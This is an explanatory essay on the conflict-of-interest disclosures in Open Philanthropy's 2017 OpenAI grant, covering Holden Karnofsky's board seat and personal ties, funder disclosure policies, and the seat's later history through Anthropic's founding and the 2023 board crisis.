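# Conflict-of-interest disclosures in Open Philanthropy's 2017 OpenAI grant writeup

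## What did the grant page disclose, and what did it leave unsaid?

In March 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a research nonprofit little more than a year old. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed on its public grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties were a conflict of interest, meaning private interests that could sway an official decision or reasonably seem to. How much they mattered depends on who judged OpenAI worth funding and who approved the money, and the grant page gives little detail about either.

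### The organisations and the people

In early 2017, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was not yet a separate organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2016), an AI safety group that received grants from Open Philanthropy, described it as a joint initiative of staff from the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna, who was also Open Philanthropy's president. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell in 2007, according to a short 80,000 Hours biography, and later co-founded Open Philanthropy.

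OpenAI had launched in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its launch announcement, republished by the Future of Life Institute (2015), OpenAI reported commitments of $1 billion from backers including Altman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, and said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. It had no for-profit arm yet.

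Dario Amodei and Christiano both worked on AI safety, and in 2016 they were among the co-authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper setting out research questions on accidents in machine learning. MIRI noted that four of the paper's authors were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, meaning outside experts it consulted on AI. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's 2016 post on why the funder was taking up the subject, listed an approach from Christiano's blog among the technical problems worth pursuing. Daniela Amodei appears on the grant page only as Dario's sister and Karnofsky's fiancée. The siblings later started the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, both in 2021 according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

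### The terms and the case for them

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. He expected to push for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) where promising work existed, for close analysis of future policy problems, and for good basic research.

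Open Philanthropy was open about paying for access. It thought general support would probably do some good on its own, but wrote that the case "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. It wanted to get close to one of the few organisations outside academia and government that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution), were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind fitted this description best, and that a third company, Vicarious, might also fit, but it knew too little about Vicarious to tell. It hoped that closeness to such a lab would lead to more safety research there, make the subject more respectable elsewhere, and teach Open Philanthropy about the field.

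OpenAI in particular appealed to Open Philanthropy because its leaders seemed "highly value-aligned with us" while starting from different assumptions. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secure. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements, though it expected some to arise.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy "responded with the proposal for this grant". The resulting partnership combined general support with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's own chief. The page omits who at Open Philanthropy came up with this arrangement and what OpenAI had originally requested.

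### How big was it?

The grant was nearly three times the size of Open Philanthropy's 2016 AI grants combined, which Karnofsky put at about $11 million in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to surprise readers and gave several reasons for it, while warning that it could not convey its full thinking. The most important reason was that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

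The grant's size relative to OpenAI's resources depends heavily on how those resources are measured. The spending and contribution figures below come from the nonprofit's tax filings, as summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| Yardstick | Amount | The grant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges announced at OpenAI's launch | about $1 billion | $30m ÷ $1,000m = 3% |
| OpenAI's spending in 2016 | $11.2 million | $10m ÷ $11.2m = 89% |
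| OpenAI's spending in 2017 | $28.7 million | $10m ÷ $28.7m = 35% |
| Contributions to OpenAI, 2016 to 2019 | $130.5 million | $30m ÷ $130.5m = 23% |

The 35% figure assumes that the first $10 million arrived in calendar 2017, which the summary of the filings doesn't show. Even so, the $1 billion pledge is a poor guide to the grant's relative size, because four years of recorded contributions came to about 13% of the pledged amount. If the first payment did arrive in 2017, it would have covered more than a third of OpenAI's spending that year. One annual payment also nearly equalled OpenAI's entire budget for 2016, the last full year before Open Philanthropy decided to make the grant.

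Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it often hesitated to provide too much of any one organisation's funding, but that it was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other "significant sources of revenue". OpenAI did have such sources, but the page gives no figure for them, and an outside reader in 2017 who knew only the billion-dollar headline figure would have taken Open Philanthropy for a minor donor.

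### The two sentences

The grant page's "Relationship disclosures" section is 31 words long. It is the fifth of six sections, between the account of the process and the list of sources. Open Philanthropy used the term "relationship disclosure" for a statement of personal or professional ties between its people and a grantee.

The first ties the page disclosed were professional. In one present-tense sentence, Open Philanthropy called Amodei and Christiano both "OpenAI researchers" and "technical advisors to Open Philanthropy", so both men held both roles when the page went up. Open Philanthropy didn't give dates for either role or say whether the advisors were paid.

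In the same sentence, the page discloses that the two "live in the same house as Holden", and in the second sentence that Karnofsky "is engaged to Dario's sister Daniela". He was therefore about to help oversee an organisation that employed two of his housemates, one of whom would soon be his brother-in-law.

The two-sentence disclosure is direct and more personal than most funders would put on a public website, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether the ties had affected the decision or what it had done about them. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, the donors' own record of the grant, repeats the terms, the board seat and the rationale but does not disclose the relationships. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default in August 2017 and took down most of the old ones, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, but this one stayed up.

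### Where the ties could touch the decision

The conflict of interest could have most directly affected the choice of grantee. Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best candidates was "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Three sections later, the page discloses that two of those advisors worked for OpenAI. Its account of the process also lists the advisors among the people with whom Open Philanthropy discussed the grant.

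The judgment could still be right. Few people who followed the field in 2017 would have left OpenAI or DeepMind off a list of leading labs with ambitions of this kind, so an advisor's employer need not have influenced the answer. Bias is a greater risk in judging whether OpenAI's leaders shared the funder's values and whether a board seat would give real influence over them. A housemate's impression could count for a great deal on both questions, and the page does not give the evidence behind either answer.

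Open Philanthropy also counted some of the ties in the grant's favour. Early in the writeup, it said that "some informal relationships already exist" between the two staffs and that these, along with both organisations' being in San Francisco, would help communication. The phrase is vague, and only the disclosure near the end specifies any of the relationships. The advantage was probably real, because a director who knows the staff hears things a stranger would not, but the same closeness also creates a conflict of interest.

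Karnofsky had described a version of this danger in a 2016 post, which listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about AI as a cause. He worried that his organisation's closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) were overly reinforcing its views, but he did not think the concern was enough to reject the cause. He had also looked for disagreement, requesting 35 conversations with AI researchers his team did not know well and holding 25 of them. But those conversations were about the cause as a whole and took place well before the OpenAI grant.

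For the grant itself, Open Philanthropy reported visits to OpenAI's office, talks with its leadership, and discussions with "a number of other organizations", including AI labs and groups focused on safety. Those organizations would have been a check on the advisors if they had real influence on the decision, but the page doesn't give their names or opinions. It also doesn't describe any technical assessment of OpenAI's research like the one Open Philanthropy had commissioned for a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, a sixtieth of the size. For that grant, five papers and results went through what Open Philanthropy called "a fairly extensive review process". Open Philanthropy set up that review because it found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, which at least partly explains the difference in treatment.

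OpenAI staff reviewed the grant page before publication. Such review was routine for grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), a page from the same month about an Oxford research group, carries the same notice, and so do the pages on MIRI. Still, the other party to the disclosed ties saw the text first, and nobody outside can tell what, if anything, changed as a result.

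### What is missing

Several facts that a reader would want in order to weigh the ties are absent from the page:

- who the grant investigator was, that is, the staff member who examined the grant and made the case for it
- who gave final approval
- whether there was any recusal, meaning that someone stepped out of the decision because of a conflict of interest
- whether the advisors consulted on this grant included Amodei and Christiano
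- where Daniela Amodei worked at the time

Other documents narrow some of these gaps. Open Philanthropy noted that the grant's investigator had reviewed the page but not written it, without naming that person. By October 2017 such pages could include a name, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* has Nick Beckstead's at the top. The March page on the Future of Humanity Institute has no name there, so the omission on the OpenAI page looks like normal practice at the time rather than special treatment. Karnofsky wrote that Daniel Dewey worked on AI full-time, while Beckstead, Helen Toner and Karnofsky spent part of their time on it. Any of the four could have led the investigation, and nothing published at the time rules out Karnofsky.

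The evidence on final approval is much firmer. Toner, who managed the logistics of grantmaking, had described the procedure in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, a post that Open Philanthropy updated in the month of the grant. In that version, Open Philanthropy stated that an investigator "needs signoff from both Cari Tuna and Holden Karnofsky". (The copy now online refers instead to "senior program staff and/or members of the Leadership team".) Karnofsky also named both people in his review of 2016, where he defined a "recommended" grant as one that an investigator had put forward and that "Cari and Holden" had approved. Three months after the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, again identified himself and Tuna as the people who signed off.

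This strongly implies that Karnofsky approved the grant that put him on OpenAI's board, and that Tuna had to approve it too. The disclosure lists no tie between her and OpenAI's staff. There was also a further, mostly formal step. Open Philanthropy explained that it spoke of "recommending" grants because most of them came out of a donor-advised fund, an account at a host charity that makes the final legal decision.

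The grant page does not mention whether Karnofsky recused himself. A recusal would have been an exception to a written rule, and the disclosure was the natural place to mention it, so the omission makes a recusal less likely but does not rule it out. OpenAI's tax record does not settle the question. ProPublica labels the 2017 filing "Reported conflict of interest transactions", but it gives the same label to the 2016 filing, which covers a period before the grant, and its summary does not identify the transactions. The summary lists Karnofsky as a director in 2017 with no pay from OpenAI, so his interests in the board seat did not include a salary.

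It is harder to tell whether Amodei and Christiano advised on this grant. Open Philanthropy referred to "our technical advisors" without exception, which, plainly read, includes everyone in that role. The group was small, and two of the four advisors whom MIRI had mentioned six months earlier were OpenAI employees by March 2017. Open Philanthropy may have added other advisors by then, or left the two men out of the discussions. If it did leave them out, it didn't say so, although that would have been an easy way to reassure readers.

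Daniela Amodei's employer matters because a fiancée on the grantee's payroll would have been a closer financial tie than a future brother-in-law. ProPublica's summary of OpenAI's 2017 filing lists 13 officers and highly paid staff, and she is not among them. But the list also omits Dario Amodei, who did work at OpenAI, so her absence doesn't show that she worked elsewhere.

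## How did Open Philanthropy handle conflicts of interest, before and after 2017?

When Open Philanthropy approved the OpenAI grant, it did not automatically exclude people with personal ties to a grantee from the decision. Staff told the decision-makers about any relevant relationship, the decision-makers weighed it, and Open Philanthropy disclosed it on the public grant page. Five months after the OpenAI page went up, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default. It later adopted a more formal policy under which its lawyers could require recusal.

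### The case against automatic recusal

Under its policy on relationship disclosures, Open Philanthropy required grant investigators to report their personal ties internally, and urged them to report a tie if they were unsure whether it mattered. It reasoned that investigators were well connected in their fields and sometimes knew the people seeking money, so it would miss some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every grant with a personal connection.

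Karnofsky made a longer and more personal version of the argument in a 2016 Open Philanthropy post on "hits-based giving", the idea that a few enormous successes may account for most of a funder's impact. He treated a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equal to one certain to prevent 500. A funder who reasons this way can tolerate many failures but loses a great deal by missing one big success. Karnofsky thought the people who most closely shared his values were especially valuable sources of ideas. Some were his friends, and he lived with some of them. He wrote that asking friends to recuse themselves from advising him or seeking grants would deprive him of some of the opinions he valued most.

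He accepted that close relationships greatly raised the risk of biased judgment, and listed five precautions:

- telling decision-makers about relevant connections
- actively seeking other viewpoints and the best counterarguments
- having key staff understand the main issues themselves, where practical, instead of relying on friends and advisors
- asking how relationships might be distorting their view
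- getting input from staff without conflicts of interest

For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy talked with outside groups, which was consistent with its aim of seeking other viewpoints. But it also relied on its technical advisors, which was less consistent with its aim of understanding the issues independently.

Karnofsky's argument is a better defence of listening to friends and funding organisations that employ them than of letting someone with a close tie approve the grant. If one approver steps out, the remaining decision-makers can still hear what that person knows, and the grant can still go ahead. Recusal does have a drawback in a small organisation, and Karnofsky wanted few decision-makers because he thought compromise among many people rarely produced exceptional choices. With only two people signing off on grants, a recusal would have removed half of them, but a bias in either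 one also mattered more.

### The end of public disclosure

Public disclosures were fairly rare overall but common for AI grants. In a table dated 12 August 2017, Issa Rice, under the GitHub name riceissa (2017), marked disclosures for 26 of about 200 Open Philanthropy grants, or about 13%. Six of the 11 grants concerned with AI risk had disclosures, including OpenAI's. Grants without disclosures could still have involved unpublished ties. In a companion database, Rice found that disclosures for three grants named Karnofsky. Those grants totalled $33.3 million, 90% of which went to OpenAI.

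Open Philanthropy had already begun to publish less. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that the organization would no longer write in detail about every grant. He argued that its reasons had become harder to explain publicly, for example because it relied on technical advisors in AI. He also cited the risks of harassment and misinterpretation in controversial areas. The post replaced the goal of near-complete openness with a more selective one, but did not announce an end to relationship disclosures.

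Open Philanthropy changed how it disclosed relationships in August 2017. It explained that its thinking about what was important to share had evolved, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It removed most of the old disclosures from its website and edited Karnofsky's post on hits-based giving to reflect the new practice, though the edited post still mentions that he lived with friends who shared his interests.

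Open Philanthropy left a few disclosures up, either because people had already discussed them publicly elsewhere or because they were important to understanding the basic case for a grant. It did not say which reason applied to OpenAI. Both are plausible, because the size of the grant made public discussion likely and Open Philanthropy counted informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage on the grant page. An April 2024 copy of the page still includes the disclosure. The funder has since moved to a new website under the name Coefficient Giving.

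Vipul Naik, who funded some of Rice's work on Open Philanthropy, lists two of his Facebook posts from 2017, one about the OpenAI grant on 31 March and one about the disclosure change on 30 August. If the March post or its replies covered the personal ties, that would fit the "already discussed" ground, but Naik's list gives only the posts' subjects.

Karnofsky (2017) announced that Open Philanthropy had become legally independent of GiveWell on 1 June 2017. Open Philanthropy had made the OpenAI grant before the separation, and it stopped routinely disclosing its ties afterwards, while GiveWell kept publishing its own. The two organisations had different reasons for openness, since GiveWell asks the public to follow its recommendations, while Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few wealthy donors.

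### The later conflict-of-interest policy

By August 2025, Open Philanthropy had a public summary of an internal policy covering all its staff. For grants, the procedure was as follows:

1. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grantmaking. It includes family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees.
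2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year, and preferably whenever a new conflict arises.
3. The legal team reviews it, consulting leadership and, where appropriate, the investigator.
4. The legal team draws up a "material conflicts" list of ties that require action.
5. The investigator takes the required action, which can mean telling the other approvers, having an independent reviewer assess the grant, or withdrawing from the investigation. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, whether suitable reviewers are available, and how great the real or apparent risk of bias is.
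6. At the start of an investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and any other approvers know about the conflict and the required action.

The legal team decides how to handle conflicts that this procedure doesn't cover. Staff who fail to report a conflict may face consequences in their performance reviews, but nobody is penalised for reporting too much.

The procedure improves on the practice described in 2017 mainly because someone other than the person with the tie examines the tie and can order a remedy. But the procedure is entirely internal, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular grant involved a conflict or how the lawyers handled it.

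A June 2026 version of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps the yearly lists, the legal review and the same range of remedies. It no longer mentions a "material conflicts" list, and the legal team now "recommends mitigation measures". That sounds softer, but the policy still refers to required steps and required recusal.

A new section on nonprofit boards is more relevant to the OpenAI grant, because Karnofsky's board seat was central to the case for the grant in 2017. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from serving on boards, especially those of grantees or potential grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with a staff member's duties to the funder. It still allows board service under certain conditions, but encourages staff to consider observing board meetings or giving detailed feedback instead.

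### The 2017 facts under the later policy: the writer's application

The later policy was not in force in 2017. The writer, not Open Philanthropy, applies it to the grant here, using the 2025 procedure and the 2026 addition on board seats.

| Tie in 2017 | Likely treatment under the later policy |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei | Reportable as a romantic relationship, with a link to OpenAI through her brother |
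| Karnofsky's ties to Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher | Reportable as a close friendship, or as family given the engagement |
| Karnofsky's shared house with Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher | Probably reportable as a close friendship, or under the provision for other interests |
| Amodei's and Christiano's work as technical advisors while employed by OpenAI | Unclear, because the policy covers "team members" and may not extend to outside advisors |
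| Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board | A conflict between two official roles, which Coefficient Giving now discourages |

The policy would clearly cover Karnofsky's personal ties if he was the grant investigator. If he was only an approver, the yearly list might not have applied to him, but the general duty to report conflicts would have. Open Philanthropy also listed supervising someone who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner as an example of a conflict. OpenAI was an organisation, so the example doesn't match exactly, but the same concern applies.

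The policy's largest gap concerns advisors. It was built around the investigator's own relationships, so an investigator with no personal ties to OpenAI could have followed every step and still relied on advice from OpenAI's employees.

The mildest remedy, telling the other approvers, would have meant telling Cari Tuna about the ties before she approved the grant. She probably did know, since Open Philanthropy's practice was to tell decision-makers, and it published the ties itself. In an independent review, someone who neither worked for OpenAI nor lived with its staff could also have tested Open Philanthropy's view of OpenAI's leaders and of the board seat. Given the size of the grant and the closeness of the ties, it seems the later policy should have required at least such a review.

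Whether Karnofsky should have recused himself is harder to judge. He could have briefed Tuna, answered her questions and left the approval to her. He could still have joined OpenAI's board afterwards, although that would have created a new conflict when the grant came up for renewal. Alternatively, Open Philanthropy could have given the seat to someone without personal ties to OpenAI's staff, but it would have lost the seniority and close contacts that Karnofsky brought to the role.

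Every remedy was harder to apply to Karnofsky because he headed the organisation. The later policy relies on managers, lawyers and leadership to judge an investigator's conflicts, and its public summary has no separate procedure for a conflicted chief executive. A reviewer on Karnofsky's staff would have had to assess their boss's judgment about his own friends, and might have hesitated to reject a partnership he wanted. Tuna, as president and one of the main donors, was the obvious person to decide. Before the separation, GiveWell's board could also have decided, but Karnofsky and Tuna both sat on it, so he would have had to recuse himself there too.

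### Is disclosure without recusal enough?

Members of the effective altruism movement have debated these rules online, partly over a later grant whose Open Philanthropy investigator also sat on the grantee's board. Critics argued that one employee could simply serve on the board while another assessed the grant. They said that examining a conflict and deciding to tolerate it does not settle the matter, because that decision can be wrong. They also warned that even well-meaning people make worse decisions when they have conflicting interests, and that even the appearance of favouritism can do damage.

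Defenders replied that if a funder puts someone on a board to understand an organisation from the inside, excluding that person from the next grant decision would waste what they had learned and partly defeat the purpose of the appointment. Some also objected to treating board membership as suspect in itself. They wanted to know whether the person had a financial, reputational or social motive to favour the grantee, and saw little danger if they had joined the board only to represent the funder.

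That defence covers only part of the 2017 case. Karnofsky took his seat as the funder's representative, but his engagement and friendships were separate from that role and gave him a possible social motive. One defender also made an exception that closely fits Karnofsky's position. If the person with the conflict has too much influence in the organisation, an outsider can reasonably doubt whether anyone there can judge it impartially.

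People also disagreed about whose money was at stake. A charity that raises money from the public makes decisions for donors who cannot each consent, whereas Open Philanthropy could tell its main donors about a conflict and they could accept it. This is a good argument for giving a private funder more freedom, but it is weaker when a grant is meant to influence the development of a powerful technology, because a poor choice also affects people other than the donors.

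Critics compared Open Philanthropy with foundations that require conflicted staff to withdraw from the decision. The rules vary. Open Society Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Gift Policy* requires staff to make annual disclosures, interpret their duty to avoid conflicts broadly, and follow a separate policy when they join a grantee's board. Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff to disclose romantic and financial relationships with grantees promptly, and warns that some relationships may create "impermissible conflicts". Both policies emphasize avoiding conflicts more than Open Philanthropy did in 2017. But staff make these disclosures to their employer, so Open Philanthropy's old practice of publishing ties gave outsiders more information.

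Privacy is the main argument against returning to that practice. A public disclosure can expose the private lives of both the employee who worked on the grant and someone who had no part in it. In the online debate, one participant objected when another mentioned a relationship that the people involved had not chosen to make public, and thought the ties already disclosed were enough for a useful discussion. Routine publication might also discourage staff from reporting sensitive relationships to the decision-makers within the organization, who most need to know about them.

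GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), a page last updated in May 2025, shows that a funder can disclose a tie and also say what it did about it. One entry concerns Daniela Amodei, by then a GiveWell board member and the president of Anthropic. The heads of two GiveWell grantees serve on a trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, so she recuses herself from board decisions about those two people and their organisations. But GiveWell has not always kept people with ties out of its decisions. It also disclosed that in 2020 an incoming GiveWell executive who still worked for IDinsight gave advice that shaped a $150,000 grant to that organisation.

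A funder could also disclose how it handled a conflict of interest while leaving out the private details. For example, it could say that an approver had a close personal tie to the grantee and took no part in the decision, without mentioning an engagement or a shared house. On the OpenAI page, Open Philanthropy named the relationships but didn't explain how it had handled them.

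## What became of the board seat and the disclosed ties?

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 until sometime in 2021, but almost nothing is public about what he did there. He gave up the seat because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found a rival lab, Anthropic. He went to work at Anthropic in 2025. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and came back in September 2026 as a director of its nonprofit.

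### On the board

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI roughly weekly and press for alignment research, policy analysis and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups focused on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute. It planned to review the partnership informally each year, and more thoroughly at the end of the three-year grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, but no answers appear to be public.

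In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber pieced together the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages, and found Karnofsky listed as a director in every filing from 2017 to 2021. After Elon Musk left in February 2018, Loeber could confirm only four directors: Karnofsky, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Reid Hoffman joined the next month, and by March 2019 OpenAI was naming eight directors. That month, it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit arm under the nonprofit board's control. Karnofsky was a director during this change, the largest OpenAI had yet made to its structure, but his position on it is not public.

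Karnofsky's own account is brief. In a later podcast interview, he said that the grant had given Open Philanthropy a seat "for a few years" so that it could help with governance at a crucial early stage. He said that taking part in early decisions had brought benefits, but gave no example. He has said online that he is bound by confidentiality requirements, and that what he learned as a director or as the husband of a former employee "is not mine to freely share". He added that he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

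In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter had looked back at messages from around 2016 and debriefed with Karnofsky. The commenter said Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but warned that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. Another commenter recalled hearing second-hand that the seat had led to positive changes that a non-disclosure agreement kept private.

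None of these accounts includes a specific vote, hire or policy that a reader could check. They also aren't independent, since the commenter who had debriefed with Karnofsky relied partly on him. They make it plausible that he raised safety regularly, as he had said he would, but they can't show whether OpenAI acted differently as a result.

### The Amodeis rise at OpenAI

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. Open Philanthropy did not update the grant page, which continued to describe them as engaged.

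Fortune's short profile *Daniela Amodei* says that she joined OpenAI in 2018. This fills one gap in the 2017 disclosure, because it means that Amodei, then Karnofsky's fiancée, was not yet on OpenAI's payroll when Open Philanthropy made the grant. She joined while the grant was still running and Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board.

Online accounts disagree about when the siblings became vice-presidents, partly because Daniela Amodei held more than one such post. Fortune reports that she started as engineering manager and vice-president of people, then became senior vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) gives the later title as vice-president rather than senior vice-president. A forum user who consulted LinkedIn profiles dated her first vice-presidency to 2018, her promotion to 2020 and her brother's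 vice-presidency to 2019. This is the best available sequence, but only her arrival in 2018 and Dario Amodei's position as vice-president of research by December 2020 have firmer support. The order of events later contributed to a theory that OpenAI gave the siblings the posts to influence Karnofsky.

The promotions made Karnofsky's position more awkward, whatever the reason for them. If he was still one of the two directors overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work when his wife took charge of safety and policy, he was overseeing her.

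When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in that arm at one time, and it barred those directors from voting on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. Karnofsky later disclosed that his wife owned OpenAI equity, but not when she had received it. It is unclear whether the rules treated a spouse's stake as the director's own. He may have had to sit out some of the board's most important votes if they did, but otherwise he could have voted on matters that affected his household's wealth.

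### The split that produced Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. OpenAI expected the project to focus less on products and more on research, and Altman looked forward to a "collaborative relationship". Given that description, Karnofsky's family tie to the new venture may not have looked like a tie to a competitor.

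*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, gives a less friendly account of the departure. It traces the split to a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the chance of AI devastating civilisation. Hao also writes that Dario Amodei saw Altman's conduct as dangerous as well as dishonest, including his lack of openness about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. The chapter identifies Karnofsky as Daniela Amodei's future husband but does not discuss his board seat.

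The directors may have had to take sides in a dispute over Altman. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that the scientist who later formed Anthropic went to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They left after the attempt failed, according to the newspaper's three unnamed sources. The report dates these events to 2021, slightly later than OpenAI's own announcement, but Karnofsky was a director at the end of 2020 and for at least part of 2021.

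Ilya Sutskever gave sworn testimony about the same period in October 2025, as part of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a lawyer read out part of a memo that Sutskever had written for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. Sutskever had faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He testified that he did not know exactly what Amodei's conditions were but thought them unfair. He also confirmed writing that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against another executive, Mira Murati, and said that Murati had told him this.

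If these accounts are broadly right, Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law were involved in disputes with or about the chief executive his board supervised, a far more serious conflict of interest than any on the 2017 page. He may have recused himself from board discussions of those disputes, as many boards would expect, but there is no public evidence either way.

### Leaving the board

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, but Anthropic did not say how much. By then Karnofsky had a plain conflict of interest, because he was linked to the new company through his marriage to Daniela Amodei and through Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy.

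Loeber reports that Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI did not announce the resignation at the time, and the exact date is not public, though surrounding events narrow it down.

| Date | Event | Evidence about Karnofsky's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure | The 2020 and 2021 tax filings both list Karnofsky, so he was still a director |
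| 3 May 2021 | Former congressman Will Hurd joins the board | OpenAI's website then listed Hurd and Karnofsky together |
| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces its $124 million round | None |
| 8 September 2021 | Helen Toner joins the board | The website still listed Karnofsky for a time, and not yet Toner |
| October to November 2021 | OpenAI adds Toner to the website and removes Karnofsky | He had left by then |

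The date in the second row comes from OpenAI (2021), which announced Hurd's appointment. OpenAI left Karnofsky's name on its website when it added Hurd's, which suggests that Karnofsky was still a director in May. The removal of his name shows only the latest date he could have left the board, because OpenAI was slow to update the site. Toner's name was missing for weeks after she joined, and Loeber found that in 2019 the site, a company blog post and the tax filing gave conflicting lists of directors.

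Karnofsky therefore probably stayed at least four months after OpenAI announced the departures, and possibly as long as eleven. Nobody has said publicly whether he recused himself from discussions of Anthropic. Directors can recuse themselves without announcing it, so the silence is only weak evidence that he didn't. But OpenAI's directors would have had reason to discuss Anthropic in those months, and Karnofsky would have been hearing OpenAI's confidential plans while married to Anthropic's president.

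### Was Toner his successor?

OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment without mentioning Karnofsky or describing her as anyone's successor. Her background made her look like his replacement, since she had worked at Open Philanthropy, partly on AI, around the time of the grant. OpenAI mentioned that experience and her work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

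It seemed to Loeber that Karnofsky had picked Toner, since the two had a shared history and his seat appeared to be permanent. A commenter on Loeber's essay disagreed, writing that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have forced her onto the board. In 2017, Open Philanthropy set a three-year term for the money but gave no end date for the seat. The 2021 tax filing doesn't settle the question, because it lists everyone who served at any point that year, including both Karnofsky and Toner.

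Karnofsky quite likely recommended Toner as his successor, because few people had both her expertise and his trust. Open Philanthropy is much less likely to have had a right to choose his successor. No published document gives it that power, and Altman and Brockman both publicly praised Toner's appointment.

The connection became contentious after 17 November 2023, when Toner and three other directors removed Altman as chief executive. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about a chain of associations linking Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and Karnofsky's marriage. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's time at Open Philanthropy. His own reasons for the removal did not depend on those associations. He said he had been considering it for at least a year, and his memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern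 of lying".

He did describe direct contact with Anthropic. He recalled that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that both Amodeis joined a call about it. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He remembered that Toner was the most supportive director, that he was very unhappy with the idea, and that it quickly collapsed over practical obstacles. His account of the talks is one participant's memory from nearly two years later, and it does not mention Karnofsky. Toner left the board when Altman returned that week, and no one has since held a seat publicly tied to Open Philanthropy.

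### From funder to Anthropic employee

Karnofsky's later disclosures went beyond the 2017 page because his interests had become financial. While considering a role in developing AI safety standards, he wrote that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding. She had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he was unsure the other person knew. He also accepted that the conflict might limit him to advising without formal powers, or keep him out of the area altogether.

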